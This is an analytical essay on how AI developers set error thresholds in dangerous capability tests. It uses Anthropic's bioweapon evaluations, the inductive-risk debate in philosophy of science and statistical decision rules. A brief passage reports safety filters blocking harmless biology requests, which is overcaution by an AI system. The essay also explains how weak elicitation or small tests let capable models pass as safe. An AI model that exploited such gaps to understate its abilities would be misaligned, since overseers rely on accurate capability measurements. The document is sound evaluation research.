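# Choosing Error Thresholds in Dangerous Capability Tests as a Value Judgment

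## What a dangerous capability test decides and how it can be wrong

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers test before release whether these models can help with biological and chemical weapons, break into computer systems, or speed up AI research. Several developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

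Testers may pass a model that is dangerous or flag one that isn't. With a fixed amount of testing, making one mistake rarer generally makes the other more common, so someone has to decide what rate of each to accept. The decision depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is partly a question of values.

### From a threat to a decision

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a good example because the company published most of the steps in its assessment, though it withheld some results as too sensitive. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. It focused on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

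Naming the person matters because the same model helps some people much more than others. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares each actor's money, training and equipment to a ladder that AI can extend by a few rungs. A state laboratory starts near the top, while a novice needs many more rungs, and AI cannot supply materials.

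Testers can't ethically test the threat itself, so they use proxy tasks that stand in for parts of it. Anthropic's proxy tasks included 33 questions about biological weapons, two long virology exercises that involved designing a way to acquire a pathogen, and a virology quiz with images. Anthropic also ran an uplift trial, which compares people working with an AI model to people working without it. Groups of 8–10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude.

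*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that failure on a proxy task is evidence of safety only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy task. If there is another way to make the weapon, a low score doesn't rule it out. A high score can also mislead. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work.

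The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Anthropic used versions of the model without safeguards where it had them, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for inability. It also supplied search and biology tools, and rewrote prompts after studying failures. When elicitation is weak, a capable model gets a low score. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, raises this concern about an exercise in designing RNA sequences. The model was limited to a million tokens (fragments of words), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources, but still agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict.

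Each test produces a score, and the developer compares the score with a test cutoff. These were the main published ones for Claude Opus 4:

| Proxy test | Cutoff | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons questions | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Uplift trial, ratio of average scores | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more dangerous | 2.53× |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% reassuring, above 80% alarming | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
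| Virology quiz with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above it |

The results were mixed. The scores on the questions and the trial were reassuring, one virology task scored in the alarming range, and the other fell in between. The quiz didn't help, because an earlier model had already beaten the experts on it. The trial's upper cutoff of 5× was also of little use. The group without Claude averaged 25%, so even a perfect score in the other group would have been only 4× as high.

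Anthropic judged that 2.53× was close enough to 2.8× that, with the other evidence, it could not rule out significant help to a novice. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan as saying "we're not sure if we can rule out the risk". Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards, including tighter cybersecurity and systems to detect and refuse harmful requests.

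The decision is often about who gets which version of a model. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer.

### Three thresholds

People use the word "threshold" for three different things in these discussions.

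A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, the CB-1 threshold in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. This threshold describes what could happen in the world without giving a number.

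A *test cutoff* is the score on a particular test that testers take as a sign that the capability threshold may have been reached. The cutoff for the long virology tasks in that system card was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic still wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and conservatively treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed. In 2025 it had judged Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than Opus 4, to be below the capability threshold even though it beat the experts' average on the virology quiz.

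An *error threshold* is the highest rate of misses, or of false alarms, that a decision-maker will tolerate. For example, a rule might let no more than 5 in 100 of the models truly above the capability threshold pass as safe. Anthropic's account of the bioweapon tests on Opus 4 contains cutoffs and scores but no such rate, and a cutoff alone doesn't determine one. The same cutoff of 27 out of 33 could produce many misses or few, depending on how well the questions measure the danger and how consistently people grade the answers. Anthropic considered the grading of those questions unreliable.

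*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers setting cutoffs by using human experts' performance as a reference point, calibrating against more realistic simulations, or relying on expert judgment with a safety margin added. According to the report, one of the hardest parts of the work is deciding what score shows that a model really lowers the barriers to harm.

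People often argue past each other because they have different thresholds in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have triggered the company's next biological threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Quoting the definition of CB-2 would not answer him, because what he found missing was a test cutoff. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the tests capture the danger of amateurs making bioweapons at all, which is a question about the link between the test cutoff and the capability threshold. A critic who wants a company to "be more cautious" might want it to guard against lesser kinds of help, react to lower scores, or accept fewer misses, and a company could do one of these without the others.

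### Two ways to be wrong

Set what is true of the model against what the testers conclude, and there are four possibilities:

| | Verdict: below the capability threshold | Verdict: above the capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is really above it** | Miss (false negative) | Correct alarm |
| **Model is really below it** | Correct clearance | False alarm (false positive) |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that pass. People easily confuse it with the share of passing models that are dangerous, which also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a test passes 10% of dangerous models and fails 10% of safe ones. If 10 models in 100 are dangerous, 1 of them passes along with 81 safe ones, so about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. If 90 in 100 are dangerous, 9 of them pass along with 9 safe ones, so half of the models that pass are dangerous.

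The table has no column for "unable to rule out", but Anthropic adds safeguards in such cases, which in practice puts them in the right-hand column. If Claude Opus 4 could not have helped a novice much, those safeguards burdened its users as a false alarm would, even though Anthropic never asserted that the model was dangerous. It is also hard to find out afterwards whether the alarm was false, because the absence of a disaster could mean either that the model was not dangerous or that the safeguards worked.

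### The statistical terms

The *sample size* is the number of observations, which may be tasks, repeated attempts or human participants. A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance alone might have moved the estimate. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

The uplift trial shows why the range matters. Anthropic reported average scores of 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% ± 13% without it. If those margins are ranges for the two averages, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3, which covers both cutoffs. If they describe the spread among individual participants, a rough 95% interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.7, which still includes values on both sides of 2.8.

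A *null hypothesis* is the claim that a tester rejects only if the evidence against it is strong enough, and the *alternative hypothesis* is the competing claim. The *significance level*, often 5%, is the highest rate at which the tester is willing to reject a true null hypothesis. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is there.

The choice of null hypothesis determines which error the significance level limits. If the null is "this model is not dangerous", a 5% significance level limits false alarms to 5% but does nothing to limit misses. The miss rate depends on the test's power, and a small test with low power will miss most dangerous models. If the null is "this model is dangerous", the same 5% limits misses, and when the test is uninformative, the model is still presumed dangerous.

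Authors differ on which hypothesis to call the null, so they also use error terms differently. If the null is that the model is dangerous, "false positive" may mean wrongly declaring it safe. From here on, a miss means a dangerous model judged safe, whichever hypothesis a study calls the null.

The terms Anthropic used in 2025 come close to the two set-ups, although the company did not present its tests as formal hypothesis tests. It called most of them "rule-out" evaluations, meant to establish that a model is below a capability threshold. "Rule-in" evaluations are meant to show that a model has crossed one, and they require stronger and more consistent performance. Failing to show that a model has crossed a threshold falls far short of showing that it is below it. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about simulations of an attack, where a negative result may reflect the design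 of the experiment or too few participants to detect an effect.

### Trading one error for the other

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a test has 20 independent tasks. A dangerous model would succeed at each with probability 50%, and a harmless one with probability 20%. The testers raise the alarm if the number of successes reaches a cutoff.

| Number of tasks | Alarm at | Misses | False alarms |
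|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 successes | 41% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 7 successes | 6% | 9% |
| 20 | 5 successes | 0.6% | 37% |
| 40 | 14 successes | 2% | 2% |

Lowering the cutoff from 10 successes to 5 nearly eliminates misses but flags more than a third of harmless models. Arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one row over another as long as the test has 20 tasks. Only the last row, which keeps the cutoff at 35% but doubles the number of tasks to 40, has lower rates of both misses and false alarms than the row with 7 successes.

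Adding tasks helps only if the test is sound. Suppose poor elicitation lowers a dangerous model's success rate from 50% to 30%. With 20 tasks and a cutoff of 7, the share of dangerous models the test misses rises from 6% to 61%. Doubling the number of tasks raises it further, to 70%, because a larger sample measures the wrong success rate more precisely. Improving the elicitation or the proxies would help instead.

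### What each error leads to

After a miss, a company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the CB-1 protections include automatic filters on conversations, a reward programme for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. If a model wrongly passes, the company could release it without any of these, and a novice could then get the help that the test was meant to detect.

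After a false alarm, the company spends money and time on protections that the model did not need, and people with legitimate work lose access or wait for it. Some of this harm occurs even when the alarm is correct, because safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Those false positives were harmless requests stopped by a filter, not wrong verdicts on the model. But a wrong verdict can lead a company to add such a filter, and every harmless request the filter then stops is part of the harm caused by the false alarm.

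The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That is hard to dispute when flagging a model leads only to more testing. It is less obvious how to weigh a missed capability against months of restrictions on vaccine researchers.

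## Why setting an error rate requires a value judgment

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot accept or reject a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be. On his view, scientists testing for a dangerous capability have to weigh a missed danger against needless restrictions before policymakers take up the results. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Several replies to it amount to proposals for reporting results without making that judgment, so they matter to anyone who has to write up a dangerous capability test.

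### Rudner's argument

Rudner first set aside some easier arguments. Choosing to do science at all reflects a value, and so does choosing one problem over another, but both choices come before the research. Scientists also have ordinary human biases, but a good scientist tries to keep them out. Rudner wanted to show that values enter the method itself, even in the hands of a perfectly unbiased scientist. The argument runs as follows:

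1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient before accepting that hypothesis, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Evidence with the same sample size and the same uncertainty could therefore be good enough for the buckles but too weak for the drug.

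Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms. The claim that an AI model is below a capability threshold is similar to the drug and bomb examples, because wrongly accepting it could cause serious harm.

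In a statistical test, the significance level or confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be to count as "strong enough". Rudner quoted a textbook that listed 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels and stated that there was "nothing sacred" about them. Many scientists copy the 5% without thinking about harm, and Rudner was not making a claim about what they think, but they still take on the risk. In the 20-task test described earlier, a tester who sets the alarm at 7 successes out of habit has accepted a 6% miss rate.

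The term *inductive risk* comes from Carl Hempel's 1965 essay "Science and Human Values" and means the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one on incomplete evidence. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) recounts that Hempel distinguished four possible outcomes, two correct and two mistaken, as in the earlier table of verdicts. Hempel held that we can't judge whether a rule for accepting hypotheses is good without first deciding how good or bad each outcome is. If no practical action depends on the hypothesis, we can decide this by the aims of science, such as building reliable and systematic knowledge. The practical consequences also count when people will act on the hypothesis.

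Hempel also held that values can affect how much evidence we ask for but are never evidence themselves. For example, the fact that a company would lose money if its new model turned out to be dangerous is no reason to think the model is safe. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* criticizes people who use Rudner's argument for sharing their opponents' assumption that social values have no proper role in determining the evidence.

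### Errors that come before the verdict

Rudner and Hempel placed the value judgment at the end of the research, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists take inductive risks much earlier. Her example is dioxin, a pollutant that regulators assessed largely through cancer studies on rats. If a study overestimates dioxin's harm, regulators will probably be too strict, which costs industry money. Underestimating the harm will probably lead them to be too lax, which harms public health.

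The most familiar choice is the significance level. A stricter level reduces false alarms but increases misses. Researchers could reduce both kinds of error by using more animals, but a two-year study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Pathologists faced a less obvious choice when they examined the livers. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the central study in 1978, and pathologists examined its slides of female rat livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They reported different numbers of tumours from the same slides. The seven pathologists of 1990 disagreed about how to classify some of the abnormalities and settled them by majority vote. A pathologist who classifies more borderline growths as malignant will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

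Blinding, where the pathologist doesn't know which rats received dioxin, would normally help because any tendency in classifying borderline growths would affect both groups equally. But the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, which contained most of the borderline growths.

Researchers then had to choose how to interpret the results. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. Some scientists inferred that dioxin does not cause cancer below a certain safe dose. Others replied that the study was too small to tell. In a group of 50 rats, a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate would add only half a case on average. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as the United States and other countries that assumed some risk at any dose.

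Capability testers face similar judgments. Someone grading a virology protocol that is correct except for one vague step is in the pathologist's position. A tester who concludes from a small test with no successes that the model lacks the ability is reasoning like the scientists who inferred a safe dose.

Douglas set limits on the role of values in science. She thought scientists could ignore the consequences of error when error is very unlikely, or when a mistake would affect nothing outside the field. She also thought that wanting to find a tumour should not lead a pathologist to see one.

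An obvious reply to the slide example is that the pathologists did not have to choose one way of treating the borderline cases. They could have published two totals, one counting those cases as harmless and one counting them as malignant, and left the decision to whoever used the results.

### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey had already defended a general version of that reply in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956). Rudner held that scientists must make value judgments because they accept hypotheses. Jeffrey thought that if accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, then accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. In his view, scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the rest to the people who have to act.

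Jeffrey's example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to know whether this is true before vaccinating a child, and a vet before vaccinating a monkey. The doctor should demand more certainty than the vet, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

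This is a strong argument, and AI companies face the same situation. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model released to different users. How sure the company should be that the model cannot help a novice build a weapon depends on whether novices can access it, so a single verdict of "safe enough" could be right for both releases only by luck.

Rudner anticipated the objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. The evidence does not fully verify that hypothesis either, so the scientist still has to judge that the evidence is strong enough.

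Rudner's answer is weaker than it appears. I can be 70% confident that it will rain without accepting any further hypothesis about my confidence. If I'm unsure of the probability itself, I can average over the possibilities, so someone who gives equal weight to a 2% risk and a 10% risk can report 6%. MacGillivray, in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, makes this point against Douglas, who had revived Rudner's answer. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, considers an idealised Bayesian scientist, who holds degrees of belief and revises them by the rules of probability, and concludes that the argument does not show that such a scientist must make ethical or social value judgments.

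Real evaluators fall well short of this ideal. They cannot attach a probability to every grading decision and every assumption about elicitation, so they treat most of them as settled. They also have to publish something that other people can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion on this basis and argues that the form in which science advisers have to communicate their results forces them to make value judgments. If a reporting template offers only "low", "moderate" and "high" risk, an evaluator whose estimate lies between two of these has to choose whether to overstate or understate the risk.

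Jeffrey seems right that a probability is usually more useful than a verdict, and that reporting one removes a large value judgment from the evaluator's work. Rudner's answer fails as a logical argument, but it points to a practical problem, since the evaluator reaches the probability through many smaller decisions that nobody has time to turn into probabilities.

### Accepting a claim without acting on it

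Isaac Levi disagreed with both of them. According to Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that accepting one means choosing to act on it. A scientist might accept on scientific standards alone that a drug is non-toxic and still, because of the stakes, refuse to support its general use until others have tested it further.

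Levi admitted that scientists need some minimum probability before they accept a hypothesis, but he denied that their preferences, or those of the people they work for, have to determine it. Audi adds that a scientist may have adopted a standard beforehand for reasons purely to do with evidence and truth. Levi also allowed scientists to suspend judgment, rather than accept the null hypothesis, when a test fails to reject it.

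This is plausible for research that adds to general knowledge, but it fits a capability test badly, because the company runs the test to make a decision. Under a safety framework, writing that a model is "below the capability threshold" permits the company to use weaker safeguards. As Levi's distinction allows, an evaluator can privately believe that the model is harmless and still decline to write this, but writing it is an action with consequences. The company also cannot suspend judgment for long, because it must either release the model with some set of safeguards or hold it back. Anthropic treated its doubts about Claude Opus 4 as it would have treated a finding of danger. Another company could respond to the same uncertainty by releasing its models under weaker safeguards whenever the evidence was unclear.

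In a 2013 defence of value-free science, Gregor Betz recommended hedging. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) describes how scientists can make their claims conditional, state the uncertainty, or defer judgment. This works better than one might expect, because a claim hedged enough becomes almost certain, and Douglas herself allows scientists to ignore the consequences of error when error is very unlikely.

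Hedging makes a claim less informative. "The success rate lies between 0 and 100 percent" is certain to be true but useless. The evaluator has to choose a point between that and a flat verdict, and the choice depends partly on what readers need the claim for.

Betz also had a political worry, which MacGillivray shares, that scientists have no special authority to say which social consequences are worse. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* further argues that concern for society is itself a reason for individual scientists not to weigh social consequences in their work. Both objections are about who should make the judgment, so someone could accept them and still agree with Rudner that it has to be made. Most specialists still side with Rudner and Douglas. In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus among philosophers who study the subject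 that value-free science is untenable, and finds that recent defences of it generally fail.

### Leaving the values to decision analysis

MacGillivray thinks the debate rests on an outdated picture of risk assessment as a series of yes-or-no tests. American food law once used such a test in the Delaney Clause, which barred any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The rule became unworkable as chemists got better at detecting carcinogens and found many more of them in food than expected, some far more potent than others. Regulators now mostly want to know how large a risk is and what each response would achieve.

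MacGillivray therefore wants risk assessors to estimate as accurately as they can, without leaning towards caution or leniency, and to show how their estimates change under different assumptions. Values enter afterwards through decision analysis, which involves listing the available actions, estimating the outcomes of each, stating how good or bad those outcomes would be, and comparing the actions on that basis.

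One argument for this division is that nobody can judge how bad an error is without knowing how people will respond. Overestimating a flood risk is a serious error if the government moves a town, but a minor one if it improves its evacuation plan. The harm from a false alarm about an AI model likewise depends on whether it leads to more tests or to restrictions. MacGillivray also complains that philosophers tend to equate the harm of overregulation with lost profits. Strict drug testing protects patients from bad drugs, but it also delays good ones for people who urgently need them.

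But even MacGillivray accepts that, before any decision is made, values affect which risks people study and how they frame them. He also admits that analysts can rarely describe every source of uncertainty formally, and says their effort should match the scale of the problem. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that scientific inquiry contains trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. How much effort to spend seems to be one of them. An assessor deciding whether another month of testing is worthwhile needs some idea of how much a mistake would matter, a question MacGillivray wanted to leave for later.

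### One evaluator and two sentences

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 independent attempts at a hazardous task and it fails all of them. She could report that the model does not cross the threshold, or that its success rate is between 0 and 6%, where 6% is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

In the first sentence, she takes a position on how high a success rate would be dangerous, how well the task represents the real threat, and how much risk of a miss is tolerable given the harm it could do. The second sentence leaves these judgments to her readers. A company deciding on a public release can require a lower limit than one deciding on a release to a few laboratories, and a critic who thinks 6% is alarming can say so without first working out what the evaluator meant by "threshold". This is a considerable improvement and achieves most of what Jeffrey wanted.

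The 6% still depends on decisions that she made. A few alternatives show how much:

| What the evaluator does | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 attempts, no successes, 95% confidence | 6% |
| The same attempts, 90% confidence | 4.5% |
| The same attempts, 99% confidence | 9% |
| The same attempts, but counts 3 borderline answers as successes, 95% confidence | 15% |
| 300 attempts, no successes, 95% confidence | 1% |

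She can easily avoid the value judgment in choosing a confidence level by publishing the raw count of 0 out of 50 and letting readers calculate their own limits. The value judgment in scoring is harder to avoid, but she can report both a strict score and a lenient one, as the pathologists could have done. MacGillivray recommends much the same practice for any data that analysts could reasonably process in several ways. Ideally, readers would also see the borderline answers, but in biology they often can't, because a nearly correct answer may be too dangerous to publish.

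The choice of tasks is a harder problem to solve, because readers cannot recalculate the results of a test that nobody ran. Some reasons for choosing a task are purely scientific, such as how closely it resembles a step in making a weapon. But an evaluator with a fixed budget may have to choose between testing whether a model can help with viruses and whether it can help with toxins. She is more likely to miss a danger in the area she neglects, so she needs a view about which miss would be worse. Elicitation raises the same problem, because the budget for it, like the token limit in the RNA design exercise, helps determine what evaluators can find out.

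She also has to decide when to stop testing. If the model kept failing, going from 50 attempts to 300 would lower the limit from 6% to 1%. Whether that is worth the money and the delay depends on what a 6% success rate could lead to. Fifty attempts may be plenty if the task is a small step that novices can already find explained online, but stopping there is hard to defend if success would mean a working route to a pandemic virus.

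### The same judgment in machine learning

Machine-learning developers often express this kind of judgment as numbers. A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who are good risks and those who are bad risks. Developers train it on past cases and penalise its mistakes, and they can set a different penalty for each kind of mistake. A bank that worries most about unpaid loans will put a high penalty on accepting bad risks, while a bank that wants to grow will put a high penalty on turning away good ones. The two banks will get different classifiers from the same records, and nothing in the records shows which penalties are right.

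Penalizing all errors equally is also a value judgment. A developer who does this in a program that screens for cancer has decided that a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary scan. If 1 patient in 100 has cancer, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but misses every cancer.

A dangerous capability test is a classifier that sorts AI models into those above and below a capability threshold. Engineers compare a classifier's settings by plotting the share of real cases it catches against its rate of false alarms. The earlier table shows the same comparison for the cutoffs of a 20-task test. Anyone with correctly labelled cases can measure these rates, but choosing a cutoff also requires a view about harm.

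This partly supports Jeffrey, because measuring performance and choosing a setting are separate tasks. A developer can sometimes build a classifier that outputs a probability and let each user pick a cutoff. But when the penalties are built into the training, the user receives a program that already contains the value judgment. Hospitals have thousands of past patients whose diagnosis is known, but nobody has a large collection of AI models known to be capable of helping with a catastrophe. Capability testers therefore have to estimate their miss rate from assumptions, and Douglas worried about the decisions behind those assumptions.

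### Value judgments and arbitrary choices

Douglas has argued that scientists need social values to choose a standard of evidence that isn't arbitrary. On this view, the fact that error rates depend on values doesn't make one rate as good as another. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that ordinary scientific standards are not arbitrary to begin with, and they distinguish several meanings of the word.

A standard would be arbitrary if researchers chose it after seeing the results, so they fix it in advance. Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute differences in significance levels between fields to differences in sample sizes and in how many of the tested hypotheses are likely to be true. Nobody can justify drawing the line at exactly 5% rather than 5.001%, but the same is true of a line drawn for ethical reasons, and a blurred boundary can still separate clear cases. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also point out that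 researchers need shared standards to compare their results, and comparison becomes difficult if each study sets its own standard according to the stakes. In the retitled version of their preprint, *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), they defend value-freedom as an ideal for controlling errors across a scientific community over the long run.

Their case for shared standards, fixed beforehand, is convincing and applies to AI companies as much as to scientists. Their broader conclusion is harder to apply to a release decision. They think a field can aim for the best balance between making discoveries and avoiding false ones, both goals internal to science, and can rely on later studies to correct mistakes. A company usually has to decide before anyone has repeated its tests, and people outside the company would bear most of the harm if the tests missed a dangerous capability.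 So the best balance for science doesn't determine how many dangerous models it is acceptable to pass.

There can be good reasons for a value judgment. We demand more evidence about the drug than about the belt buckles because poisoning is worse than a faulty buckle, and anyone who disagrees can say why. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, argues that such judgments do not threaten the objectivity of science. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to state them, since nobody can check a judgment made unconsciously. If a company tolerates 1 miss in 100 and explains what harm it had in mind, outsiders can argue that the figure should be 1 in 1,000. A company that uses 5% because it is the default in its software has also decided how many misses to tolerate, but has given outsiders no reasons to examine.

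## From the costs of each mistake to a standard of evidence

A company that has considered the harm of each mistake still has to turn its view into a number. A company that believes a miss is much worse than a false alarm could tolerate 1 miss in 20 or 1 in 1,000. Statisticians have two main ways of choosing. In the Neyman-Pearson approach, the tester limits how often the more serious error can happen, then makes the other error as rare as possible within that limit. In the Bayesian approach, the tester states how many times worse one error is than the other and combines this with an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the model is to have the dangerous capability.

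### Limiting one error first

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often over many decisions, without hoping to learn whether any single hypothesis is true. They compared the two errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. Which error is worse depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control both risks, but that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

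Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, set out the procedure. The tester first decides which error is more important to avoid. The null hypothesis is the claim the tester would wrongly reject by making that error. The tester then limits the chance of that error to some low level and, among the tests within that limit, picks the one with the most power.

Neyman's example was an experiment on mice testing whether a chemical causes cancer. The manufacturer mainly wants to avoid condemning a harmless chemical, so its null hypothesis may well be that the chemical does not cause cancer. People who will use the chemical would start from the opposite null, that it does. Choosing the null hypothesis therefore assigns the burden of proof by determining which claim needs evidence and which holds by default.

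A single most powerful test does not always exist. Lin (2025), in *A Plea for History and Philosophy of Statistics and Machine Learning*, explains that there is one for testing whether a coin favours heads, but not for testing whether it is biased in either direction. Capability testers usually ask only whether an ability is too high, which is like asking whether the coin favours heads. Their more common problem is low power. Neyman described experiments with a 1% limit on the first error and only a 2% chance of detecting a large effect, and he thought they were not worth performing.

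### The same data under two presumptions

In the earlier illustration, a dangerous model succeeded at half of the tasks and a harmless one at a fifth. Suppose two testers use the same tasks, and each sets a 5% limit on the chance of the error they fear more. One assumes the model is safe until the results show it is dangerous, and the other starts from the opposite assumption.

| Number of tasks | Presumption | Alarm at | Misses | False alarms |
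|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | 4 successes | 81% | 0.7% |
| 5 | Dangerous | 1 success | 3% | 67% |
| 20 | Safe | 8 successes | 13% | 3% |
| 20 | Dangerous | 6 successes | 2% | 20% |
| 40 | Safe | 13 successes | 0.8% | 4% |
| 40 | Dangerous | 15 successes | 4% | 0.8% |

With 5 tasks, the verdict in most cases depends on whether the tester presumes safety or danger. A tester who presumes safety would clear a model with 2 successes, while one who presumes danger would hold it back. A company that presumes safety can clear most dangerous models by testing very little. If it has to presume danger, it has a reason to test more, because it would hold back most of its harmless models after a small test.

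With 40 tasks, the tester who presumes danger now misses more dangerous models than the one who presumes safety. If a model succeeds 13 times, the first tester clears it and the second raises the alarm. Both kept the conventional 5% error limit, even though the larger test could have achieved a much lower rate. Requiring proof of safety therefore protects against misses only as well as the chosen limit does, and testers should lower that limit as testing improves.

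The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reversed a presumption of this kind. To check whether wastewater is toxic, laboratories expose water fleas, fish or algae to it and compare them with a control group. The traditional null hypothesis was that the water is not toxic. The agency recommended limiting false alarms to 5% but set no limit on misses, so an imprecise test could miss serious toxicity. A very precise test could also fail a sample over a trivial difference.

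The EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) offers an alternative that presumes the water is toxic. In chronic toxicity tests, "toxic" means that the organisms do at least 25% worse than the control group. The agency limits misses to between 5% and 25%, depending on the type of test, and false alarms to 5% when the true effect is no more than 10%. A plant with clean water can improve its chance of passing by paying for more repetitions. The EPA rightly calls these limits "regulatory management decisions".

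*EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)* objects to the reversal because it presumes every sample is toxic until someone proves otherwise with high confidence, which raises the risk of false failures. The California Court of Appeal held in *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025) that the state could not use the test for federal discharge permits, and the state's Supreme Court agreed to review the case.

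AI companies could copy the most useful part of the method, whichever presumption they prefer. The agency defined an effect large enough to count as toxic and another small enough to count as acceptable, then set an error rate for each. A company could likewise publish a success rate it considers dangerous and a lower one it considers harmless.

### From a cost ratio to a rule for release

The Neyman-Pearson approach requires a limit on the more serious error but gives no formula for setting it. The Bayesian approach derives the limit from the cost ratio, L, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model.

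Let the loss be 1 for a false alarm, L for a miss and 0 for a correct decision. Let p be the probability, after testing, that the model is dangerous.

1. Releasing the model costs L if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × L.
2. Holding it back costs 1 if it is harmless, so the expected cost is 1 − p.
3. Releasing is at least as good as holding back if p × L ≤ 1 − p.
4. Dividing both sides by L and by 1 − p gives p/(1 − p) ≤ 1/L.

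The left side of the last line is the odds of danger, so the company should release the model only if those odds are at most 1/L after testing. With a cost ratio of 100, the odds can be no higher than 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same rule for approving production processes, and suggests that engineers' traditional fixed cutoffs implicitly approximate it.

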